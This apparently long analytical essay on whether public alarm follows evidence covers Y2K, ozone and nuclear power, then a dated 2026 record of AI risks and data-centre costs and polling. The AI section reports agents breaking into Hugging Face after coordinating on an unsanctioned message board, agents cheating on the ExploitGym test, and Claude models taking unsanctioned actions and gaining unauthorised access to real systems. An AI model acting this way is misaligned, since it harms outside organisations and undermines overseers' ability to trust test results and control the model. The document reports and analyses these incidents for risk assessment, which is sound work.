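People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming. The quiet New Year can't settle this. A quiet night had perhaps a 90% chance if the danger was grave and the repairs were good, and perhaps a 99% chance if the danger was slight. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so someone who had thought grave and slight danger equally likely should have lowered their probability of grave danger from 50% to about 48%.

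Italy and Russia started repairing the Year 2000 bug late and spent much less than the United States, yet they also had few serious failures, which suggests that the worst forecasts were exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect because they depended less on computers and could use corrected software that others had already paid for. The narrower claim that unrepaired programs would get dates wrong was correct, and many companies confirmed it beforehand by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system and watching it fail.

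### How far attention lagged

| Alarm | Main facts available | When attention rose | Likely reason for the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | 1957 | About 1970 | Promoters controlled the subject |
| CFCs and ozone | 1974 | 1974–75 | Almost no lag |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973–74 | 1974–76 | Almost no lag |
| StarLink maize | 1997 | 2000 | Regulators knew and the public did not |
| Global warming | 1979 | 1988 | Slow, abstract harm with no event |
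| Year 2000 problem | 1971 | 1997–99 | A distant deadline |

Attention came years after the facts in four of the six rows, so a long delay doesn't show that people were following a fashion. But the delays depend on which fact they are measured from. The nuclear case shows hardly any lag if it is dated from the dispute over emergency cooling instead of the 1957 estimate. A researcher should therefore choose the main fact before looking at the attention record, because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever date supports a preferred explanation.

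A decline in attention is no more reassuring than a delay. Interest in CFCs faded while the Antarctic ozone hole was opening, and interest in global warming faded as carbon dioxide built up. Some of the events that revived interest, such as the Antarctic measurements and Three Mile Island, were strong evidence, but the 1988 drought revealed very little about the climate.

### Which alarms people remember

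These cases are not a fair sample of alarms, because people remember the ones that became famous. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are sound. Ten of the sound ones become famous because the harm arrives, and 5 of the other 80 become famous as panics. Someone who studies the 15 famous cases will find that two-thirds were sound, although only one-fifth of all the warnings were.

The choice of cases can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A writer can pick the year 2000 problem to mock alarmists or the ozone hole to shame the complacent. Historians of a disaster can nearly always find someone who predicted it, but they seldom count the equally confident people who predicted disasters that never happened.

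Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made one of the few attempts to count false alarms, for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms and agreed in only four, including the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Their result is a reason to be careful about calling an alarm a "panic", but it can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false, because they left out alarms that had led to no regulation and those on which the science was still unsettled. A fair count would require listing every warning that experts published in a given year, including the unremarkable ones, and following them all for decades.

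Knowing how events turned out also changes how people judge those who didn't yet know. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those people rated that outcome as having been more likely all along, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. This bias most distorts judgments of warnings about unlikely disasters. If experts correctly give each of several disasters a 10% chance, about nine in ten won't happen, and each time somebody will call the warning a panic.

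### What people could have checked at the time

It is fairer to judge an old alarm by what people could have found out at the time. Several of these alarms included a claim that outsiders could test quickly. A company could set its computers' clocks forward to 2000 to see what failed, and a laboratory could test taco shells for StarLink corn. A reader who feared that a reactor would explode like a bomb could look up how much uranium-235 its fuel contained. There was no comparable test for the wider claims built on these facts, such as the prediction that society would collapse in January 2000.

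By the mid-1980s, computer models, ancient ice and thermometer readings all supported the case for global warming, and an error in one would not have produced the same error in the others. By contrast, the claim that normal emissions from nuclear plants would cause tens of thousands of cancer deaths a year came from a few scientists who disagreed with most radiation specialists. People could also have checked whether the cause of global warming was growing. Measurements showed that carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the years when newspapers lost interest.

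Watching how experts changed their minds as results came in helped show whether attention followed evidence. Biologists relaxed about recombinant DNA after several years of experiments, and climate scientists grew more worried through the 1980s while the public did not. This check is weaker when the experts' jobs depend on the answer, as many nuclear engineers' jobs did.

In the debate over nuclear power, counting experts was a poor substitute for evidence, because the lists of signatories contained no measurements. In January 1975, 34 American scientists, including eleven Nobel laureates, called for more nuclear power. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, came to their press conference with a letter from eight scientists, five of them laureates, opposing a rapid expansion. The Union of Concerned Scientists then collected about 2,300 signatures for a drastic cut in new construction, and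 the American Nuclear Society answered with more than 32,000 for nuclear power and coal, as Walker recounts.

In 1984 even a careful person could have underestimated the damage to the ozone layer. The best estimates of that damage had been falling for five years, and most experts had become less worried. A British team had been measuring the ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica since 1957, but had not yet published its latest results, which showed that the damage was worse than those experts thought.

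## Dating the evidence on AI systems

Historians can now date most of the facts behind earlier alarms about ozone and nuclear power. The evidence on AI is still arriving, and some of it concerns events that happened months before anyone outside a company heard of them. To judge whether attention followed the evidence, researchers need a dated record of the facts, and they have to compile it without looking at which facts made the news.

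### Choosing what goes in

Someone who builds the record from memory will list whatever they have read about, so it is safer to choose the sources first and then enter everything they publish, including the dull results. Good candidates are evaluators who test every leading model, regulators who count breaches every month, and companies that search all their own logs. Even these sources' figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a count like that grows if misuse increases or if the company gets better at catching it.

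Each entry needs a primary source and up to three dates: when the event happened, when insiders found out, and when the public could have known. In January 2026, for example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a test. Anthropic discovered this in August and published it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so public worry in the spring can't have been a response to it.

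The entry should also record what informed people expected beforehand, based on something they wrote at the time. If nobody published a forecast, the entry should leave this blank, because hindsight will bias any forecast reconstructed afterwards.

It also helps to separate four kinds of evidence. Capability is what a model can do, and misbehaviour is what it does against its instructions or its developers' intentions. Actual harm is damage to real people or organisations, and catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control. A model that can break into a network may never do so unasked, so evidence of one kind supports a claim about another only with further assumptions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, makes a similar distinction in its monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026)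 classes a British warning as a "hazard" because the harm it described had not yet happened. But the monitor is compiled from news articles, so counting its entries partly means counting news coverage again.

### Capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen tests into one index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known weakness. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models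 equal based on results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a record has to name the exact version.

An attacker must also find a weakness to exploit, and the advance in finding weaknesses was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. It also reported four false positives.

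People who followed the field expected progress, though perhaps not this much. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

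Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not tell in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By December it had results for newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that come with the public versions, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

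AI systems also became more capable outside hacking. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about sixteen times as high. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, roughly eight times the 2025 figure. These results are strong evidence for concerns about jobs, but they reveal little about whether an agent would misbehave. Even the best agent still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

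The record should also include expected results, since otherwise it would contain only surprises. In June, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This finding should barely change the views of anyone who had expected the trend to continue.

### Misbehaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026, in the same publication), reported that between 7 and 13 July about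 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, according to METR's report.

This kind of behaviour was not new, but its scale and coordination were more surprising. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. That is some evidence against a hidden plan to harm people, but it also suggests that trying to do well on a test can be enough to lead agents to attack a real company.

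Two other investigations in 2026 reported how many runs they had searched, which individual stories about misbehaviour seldom do. AISI ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5 and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs (21%) the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's own first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three cases of unauthorised access, roughly 1 in 47,000.

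Neither figure measures how often Claude misbehaves in general. The model certainly had internet access in AISI's runs and may not have had it in most of the 141,000, and "unsanctioned actions" is a broader category than unauthorised access. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found the fourth case again but no others as serious. That is reassuring, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, and the first search had missed a whole set in which it had that chance.

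People also disagree about what Anthropic's four cases show. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet, but a setup error connected it to real systems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out a critic's list, which says that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and then walked the letter back. A well-behaved model might attack a target it believed to be fake, so the break-ins alone are weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. They would be much stronger evidence if the transcripts showed that the model realised the targets were real and carried on.

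### Actual harm

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

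This should worry organisations that don't keep their systems up to date, but reassure the rest. The NCSC's chief executive said the danger came from weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale.

The NCSC had expected something like this. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, it said AI tools were highly likely to give more states and criminals the ability to break into systems. In spring 2026, The Record reported, the agency's technology chief told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates. Anyone who had believed these warnings should have changed their mind only slightly in November.

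On 3 November, officials were still saying that experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But three weeks later, the NCSC dated a rise in attacks to September. The two statements may describe different things, or victims' reports may have taken time to come in. Either way, the record should list September as the date of the attacks and 24 November as the date the NCSC told the public.

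"Marked" is also imprecise. The UK regularly counts nationally significant incidents. There were four a week, and the rate had stayed fairly steady from October 2025 to the cyber agency's 2026 conference, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The same count for the autumn would be a better test.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate. It is strong evidence that reported breaches rose, but weaker evidence that AI caused the rise. People think AI was involved in many of the breaches, but a single break-in at a shared supplier could also produce reports from dozens of its customers.

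### Catastrophe

AI has not caused a catastrophe, so the entries here are judgements about how likely one is. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights this change from the 186-page report.

METR's review of that section appeared in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the misalignment of Anthropic's models had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and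 were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

That lack of confidence limits how much the verdict should reassure anyone. Suppose METR would say "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A "low" verdict would then be about 1.6 times as likely if the risk were low as if it were high, and someone who had put the chance of high risk at 10% should lower that to about 7%.

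If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough, the reassurance also weakens with every later gain in capability. Both the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and AISI's December result came after July. In November, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with much more access to the company's data. It covers the danger that AI could take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

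With their sources and expectations, the main entries look like this.

| Made public (2026) | Fact | Source | Known or expected beforehand | Risk looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of trend at exploits | Epoch AI | Fast but slower progress | Higher |
| June | Mythos 5 roughly on trend at software | METR | The same trend | Little changed |
| August | Agents' July break-in at Hugging Face | Greenblatt | Dozens of other incidents | Higher |
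| August | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | Anthropic | Three cases disclosed in July | Higher |
| September | Four break-ins, no others as serious in 481 million transcripts | Anthropic | Three of the four | Mixed |
| October | Misalignment risk low as of July | Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's own "low" | Lower, for now |
| November | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Anthropic's launch post | 2.5% in October 2025 | Mixed |
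| November | 830 breach reports in 16 days in Japan | Nippon.com | Under 200 a month in spring | Higher |
| November | More AI-assisted attacks, through old weaknesses | NCSC | Official warnings of a rise | Mixed |
| December | Two models solve AISI's hardest network | AISI | Unclear in April | Higher |

### Working one entry through

The last column shows only the direction in which an entry should move a belief, not how far. An example for judging the distance is the claim, as it stood in April 2026, that within a year attackers using AI would break into many more organisations than before. The new evidence is that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend at writing exploits.

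A sceptic could say that a model this far ahead had a 50% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 40% chance if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The sceptic could argue that progress was already fast, the gain in finding flaws was unclear, and criminals couldn't use the model. A more worried reader could put the chances at 60% and 12%, a ratio of 5, because rivals usually catch up within months and Epoch AI expected wide access to such skills to change cybersecurity. Someone in between might choose 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2.

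| Belief before | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 24% | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 83% |

Two people who both started at 20% and accept every measurement in Epoch AI's review can therefore finish at 24% and 56%. Uncertainty in the measurement allows some of this difference. If the true lead was 3 months, the bottom of the interval, Mythos Preview was no further ahead than GPT-5.5 seemed to be, and the ratio should be close to 1. A lead of 13 months would make the sceptic's ratio of 1.25 hard to defend.

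The ratio also applies to only one claim. For the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, a ratio between 1.05 and 1.3 might be reasonable, which would raise a 5% probability to between 5.2% and 6.4%.

These numbers are judgements, and people should write them down before they see what happens next. Attacks did rise that autumn, but the NCSC described attackers using cheap open models and off-the-shelf software. The worried reader was right about the rise, but that doesn't show Mythos Preview warranted a ratio of 5.

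### Double counting and late selection

A test result and the news stories about it are one piece of evidence, like the five newspaper reports of the wet patch on the dam. With AI the repetition can be harder to spot, because technical sources also draw on one another. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's hacking tests, so Epoch AI's review overlaps with AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview. Someone who started at 20%, treated the two as independent and gave each a ratio of 2 would reach 50%, though the right answer could be little more than 33%. METR's verdict on Anthropic likewise sums up evidence that may already have its own entries.

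Picking entries after seeing which ones made news can distort the evidence even more. Suppose twelve leading models come out in a year. Each has a 3% chance of looking at least 7 months ahead of trend if progress is steady, and a 15% chance if progress has sped up. One model does look that far ahead, and it gets all the headlines. A record containing only that model gives a ratio of 15 ÷ 3 = 5 in favour of a speed-up. But the other eleven models didn't look that far ahead, which was less likely if progress had sped up. Including them multiplies the ratio by (0.85 ÷ 0.97)¹¹, or about 0.23, and lowers it to roughly 1.2, so the full record barely favours a speed-up.

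Misbehaviour can also make the record of capability unreliable. The agents in the July incident took less than four hours to work out how to cheat on ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, so later ExploitGym scores need checking before they are added to the record.

### How informed people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel surveys offer a benchmark for how much this evidence should have changed people's views. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, covers answers from 20 April to 11 May. In that survey, the institute for the first time repeated a question from the panel's opening survey in the summer of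 2025.

The institute asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level. It compared the answers of people who had taken part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

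| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These revisions are small, given how quickly AI improved over the nine months. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level. Even well-informed people who saw the same events revised their answers in opposite directions.

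The same answers seem to show a much bigger change if we count only which outcome each expert thought most likely. The share who thought "technology of the century" most likely grew from 38% to 53%. But an expert who moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36% has changed their most likely outcome while raising their expected level by only 0.02. A headline about the 15-point jump would be accurate but would mislead readers about how far most experts had moved.

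The survey also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. The panel had not answered this question before, so these dates are not revisions. Asking what other panellists will agree on is also tricky. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its write-up of an earlier survey after an error over that kind of framing.

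The panel may have been too cautious about near-term progress. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. This was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

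Other forecasters also changed their estimates only a little. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind a model of when AI will automate programming, reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. But the first survey had also found wide disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty, so an average revision of 0.20 does not describe every expert's view.

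The repeated question has two limits as a benchmark for public alarm. It measures how much respondents expect AI to matter, for good or ill, and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 42% of the public. The survey also closed two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show how far informed people changed their minds after that or after the autumn's attacks.

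## Dating the evidence on data centres

Much of the evidence on AI's dangers comes from tests that people interpret differently. Data centres leave meter readings, utility bills and planning files, so their effects should be easier to date. But those records cover different areas and are published after different delays. Companies publish their spending within weeks, while national estimates of electricity use can take a year or more.

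### Spending and electricity use

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of $32.3 billion in 2023 and $91.4 billion in 2025. These totals are worldwide and include computers as well as buildings, so they help to date the boom but don't show what was built in any one county. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) is the fullest source for locations. It lists 2,191 projects, including some that developers later cancelled, in at least 703 of the country's 3,222 counties and county equivalents.

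Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, estimated in December 2024 that American data centres had used 58 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and 176 in 2023, which was 4.4% of the national total. It forecast 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the total. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would install or how hard they would run them. All these figures include electricity used for services other than AI, such as video streaming.

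### What reached household bills

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The July 2024 auction set a price of $269.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2025, up from $28.92 the year before. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. The market's independent monitor calculated that the total would have been $9.3 billion lower without data centres, about three-quarters of the increase.

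A household that adds 3 kilowatts to peak demand would pay about $22 more a month if its utility passed on the whole increase (0.003 megawatts × $241 × 30 days). The monitor's calculation included data centres that PJM expected as well as those already running. Some customers therefore began paying in 2025 for the forecast demand of unfinished data centres.

The pattern is different in the rest of the country. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, retail electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. A grid has large fixed costs, and extra sales can spread them over more kilowatt-hours. But a new data centre raises other customers' bills when the utility has to build power plants and lines for it and the owner doesn't pay the full cost of building them.

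Household electricity prices were also rising before most of the boom. The national average rose 25%, from about 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 16.5 cents in 2024, while consumer prices in general rose about 21%. In 2026 the war with Iran pushed up energy prices again. A family whose bill jumped that summer could not tell from the bill how much of the increase was due to a data centre.

Virginia has more data centres than almost anywhere else. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission found that they were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. It also projected that their growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation. Two people could each quote one of these findings accurately and leave opposite impressions of how data centres affect household bills.

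### Water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, or roughly half a litre a day for each American. Generating their electricity used about twelve times as much. One of the main reasons published figures differ so widely is that some include this water and others don't.

A national average is a poor guide to how data centres will affect a particular town's water supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, but the Virginia commission found that most of that state's data centres used no more water than a large office building. Water use depends heavily on how a centre cools its computers, so residents need to see the plans for the particular building.

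| Effect | Established | Disputed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 4.4% of the US total in 2023 | How much of it is for AI | 6.7–12% in 2028 |
| Household bills | Higher costs in PJM from June 2025 | How far data centres raised bills elsewhere | $14–37 a month more in Virginia by 2040 |
| Water | Heavy use in some towns | Whether to count water used at power plants | 60–124 billion litres a year at the largest centres by 2028 |

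Noise is one of the established effects of data centres on some neighbours, though it depends on the site. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reports that one resident compared the droning to "a plane in the sky that never lands".

### How opinion moved

Four organisations have repeated their own questions about data centres or AI's environmental effects, and all found a large rise in opposition or concern. Change Research has the longest series, reported in *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). It asked registered voters about building data centres in three places.

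| Share opposed to building | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In their local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| Near their own home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

Most of the change came before 2026, but it continued after April. The energy news outlet Heatmap has asked voters four times about a data centre near where they live. In August 2025, about 43% were in favour and 42% against. Opposition rose to 51% by February 2026 and about three-quarters by August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

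Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports Pew Research Center surveys in which the share calling data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% between January and August. The share rose from 38% to 50% for home energy costs and from 30% to 49% for the quality of life nearby. But the share calling them mostly bad for local tax revenue also rose, from 12% to 21%, and for local jobs from 15% to 24%. If people had only been learning about power and water, their views on tax revenue should have changed much less. Some had probably read about tax breaks for developers, and others may have come to dislike data centres in general and rated them worse on everything.

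Concern about AI's effect on the environment grew too. AP-NORC found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned in July 2026, up from 41% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 38% to 60% (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*).

Gallup first asked about data centres in March 2026, in wording that paralleled its question on nuclear power. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to a nuclear plant had never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Americans have argued about nuclear power for more than half a century, so many had settled views on it, while data centres were new to most people. The comparison measures how unwelcome each would be and is weak evidence of which is more harmful.

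In April Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Smaller shares mentioned quality of life (22%), the cost of living (20%) and pollution (16%) (The Washington Times, 2026).

### A change of question that looks like a change of mind

In December, Change Research found that 42% of voters opposed building data centres across the United States. In March, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building them locally. The 29-point gap is not all a change in opinion over three months, because 52% of the voters in the December survey already opposed building in their own area. The difference in place accounts for 10 of the 29 points.

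Only 2% of Gallup's respondents took neither side, compared with 12% on Change Research's local question. Leaving out these respondents makes the comparison fairer.

| Survey | Place | Oppose | Support | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, December 2025 | United States | 42% | 45% | 48% |
| Change Research, December 2025 | Local area | 52% | 36% | 59% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Local area | 71% | 27% | 72% |
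| Change Research, April 2026 | Local area | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |

On this measure, the apparent change is 24 points. The change of place accounts for 11 of these, and the passing of time and any remaining differences between the polls account for the other 13. Answers to Change Research's own local question suggest that most of the 13 points reflect a real change over time. But opinion about local building did not reverse that winter, because most people with a view already opposed it.

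Tom's Hardware's *70% of Americans oppose data centers near their homes* made a milder version of the error when it called Gallup's result a "massive jump" from 47% in late 2025. The 47% seems to come from an Ipsos survey for the property company Redfin, which Tom's Hardware described in *Survey shows that nearly half of Americans don't want new data centers*. Ipsos also asked about a data centre nearby, but 15% of its respondents took neither side. If undecided respondents are excluded, opposition rose from 55% to 72%, which is 17 points instead of 24.

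### The November ballots

On 3 November voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Earlier in the year it had known of only five local measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictive measures that voters approved, including five complete bans, and 13 pro-data-centre measures that they rejected. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and some other developments. Miklian counted 42 questions and no exceptions, so the two counts were evidently based on different criteria.

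These votes usually happen only after residents collect signatures or a council decides the subject is worth a vote, so the towns that voted probably had more opposition than others. Even so, the restrictive side's median share in Miklian's list was 77%, close to what Heatmap had found among voters nationally in August. One could have roughly predicted the result in a typical ballot town from the national poll alone.

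### Whether the people affected are the ones opposed

If people oppose data centres because of what they have experienced, opposition should be stronger where companies have built them or where bills have risen. If opposition is much the same everywhere, most people must have formed their views in some other way. They may have picked up cues from politicians, campaigners or friends, or learned true things from the national news. A resident of Maine can read about data centres and water in Oregon and draw a sensible conclusion about a proposal in Maine.

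Living near an existing or planned data centre made little difference to people's views in Pew's survey research, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). People in northern Virginia have lived alongside data centres for many years and still resist new ones, as Zhang and Siddiki note in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*. But these residents' opposition isn't obviously stronger than that of people who have never seen a data centre.

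However, distance is a poor measure of experience. According to Fortune (2026), about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, but only 23% think there might be one near their home, including 8% who are sure. If people count five miles as near, at most about 60% of those living that close can be aware of it. If knowing about a local data centre raised opposition by 10 points, a comparison based on distance would show a difference of no more than 6 points, and less if some people farther away wrongly thought they had one nearby.

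Pew found that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. In *Survey*, Miller (2026) reports that rural residents were the most worried in a February survey by two Midwestern universities, above all about electricity costs. A month later, Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents. If rural residents are in fact more worried, that is consistent with people reacting to what developers propose to build.

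Miklian's study provides a better test because it covers what local governments did, county by county. By October 2026 they had adopted 603 moratoria and other restrictions, 534 of them in 2026, across 445 counties. Of the counties with a recorded project, 27% had a restriction, compared with 10% of the rest. Part of that gap could be due to population, since populous counties attract more projects and contain more towns that might pass a restriction.

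The timing of the restrictions helps to answer that objection and suggests that local proposals prompt local action. In an average month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. In the six months starting with a project's announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, which adds up to about one extra county in ten over the period. After that the effect was much smaller. Miklian also found a rise after announcements when comparing each county with its own earlier record, which rules out explanations based on fixed differences between counties, such as size.

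But 256 of the 445 counties, or 57.5%, had no recorded project. People in some of them had probably heard rumours of one, since developers often negotiate in secret. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a pause after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. Councils elsewhere may have wanted rules in place before anyone applied. That can be sensible even before anyone has suffered, when a pause does little harm and a finished building is hard to remove.

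Councils might also have copied one another. Miklian looked at pairs of counties where the same opposition group was active. After one county in a pair adopted a restriction, a neighbouring county adopted its own in 5 of the next 54 county-months, compared with a normal rate of about one in 900. But after accounting for other differences, the estimated effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. Even a clear effect could have been either copying or learning, because a group that brings a draft ordinance to another county may also bring evidence, such as a utility's rate filing.

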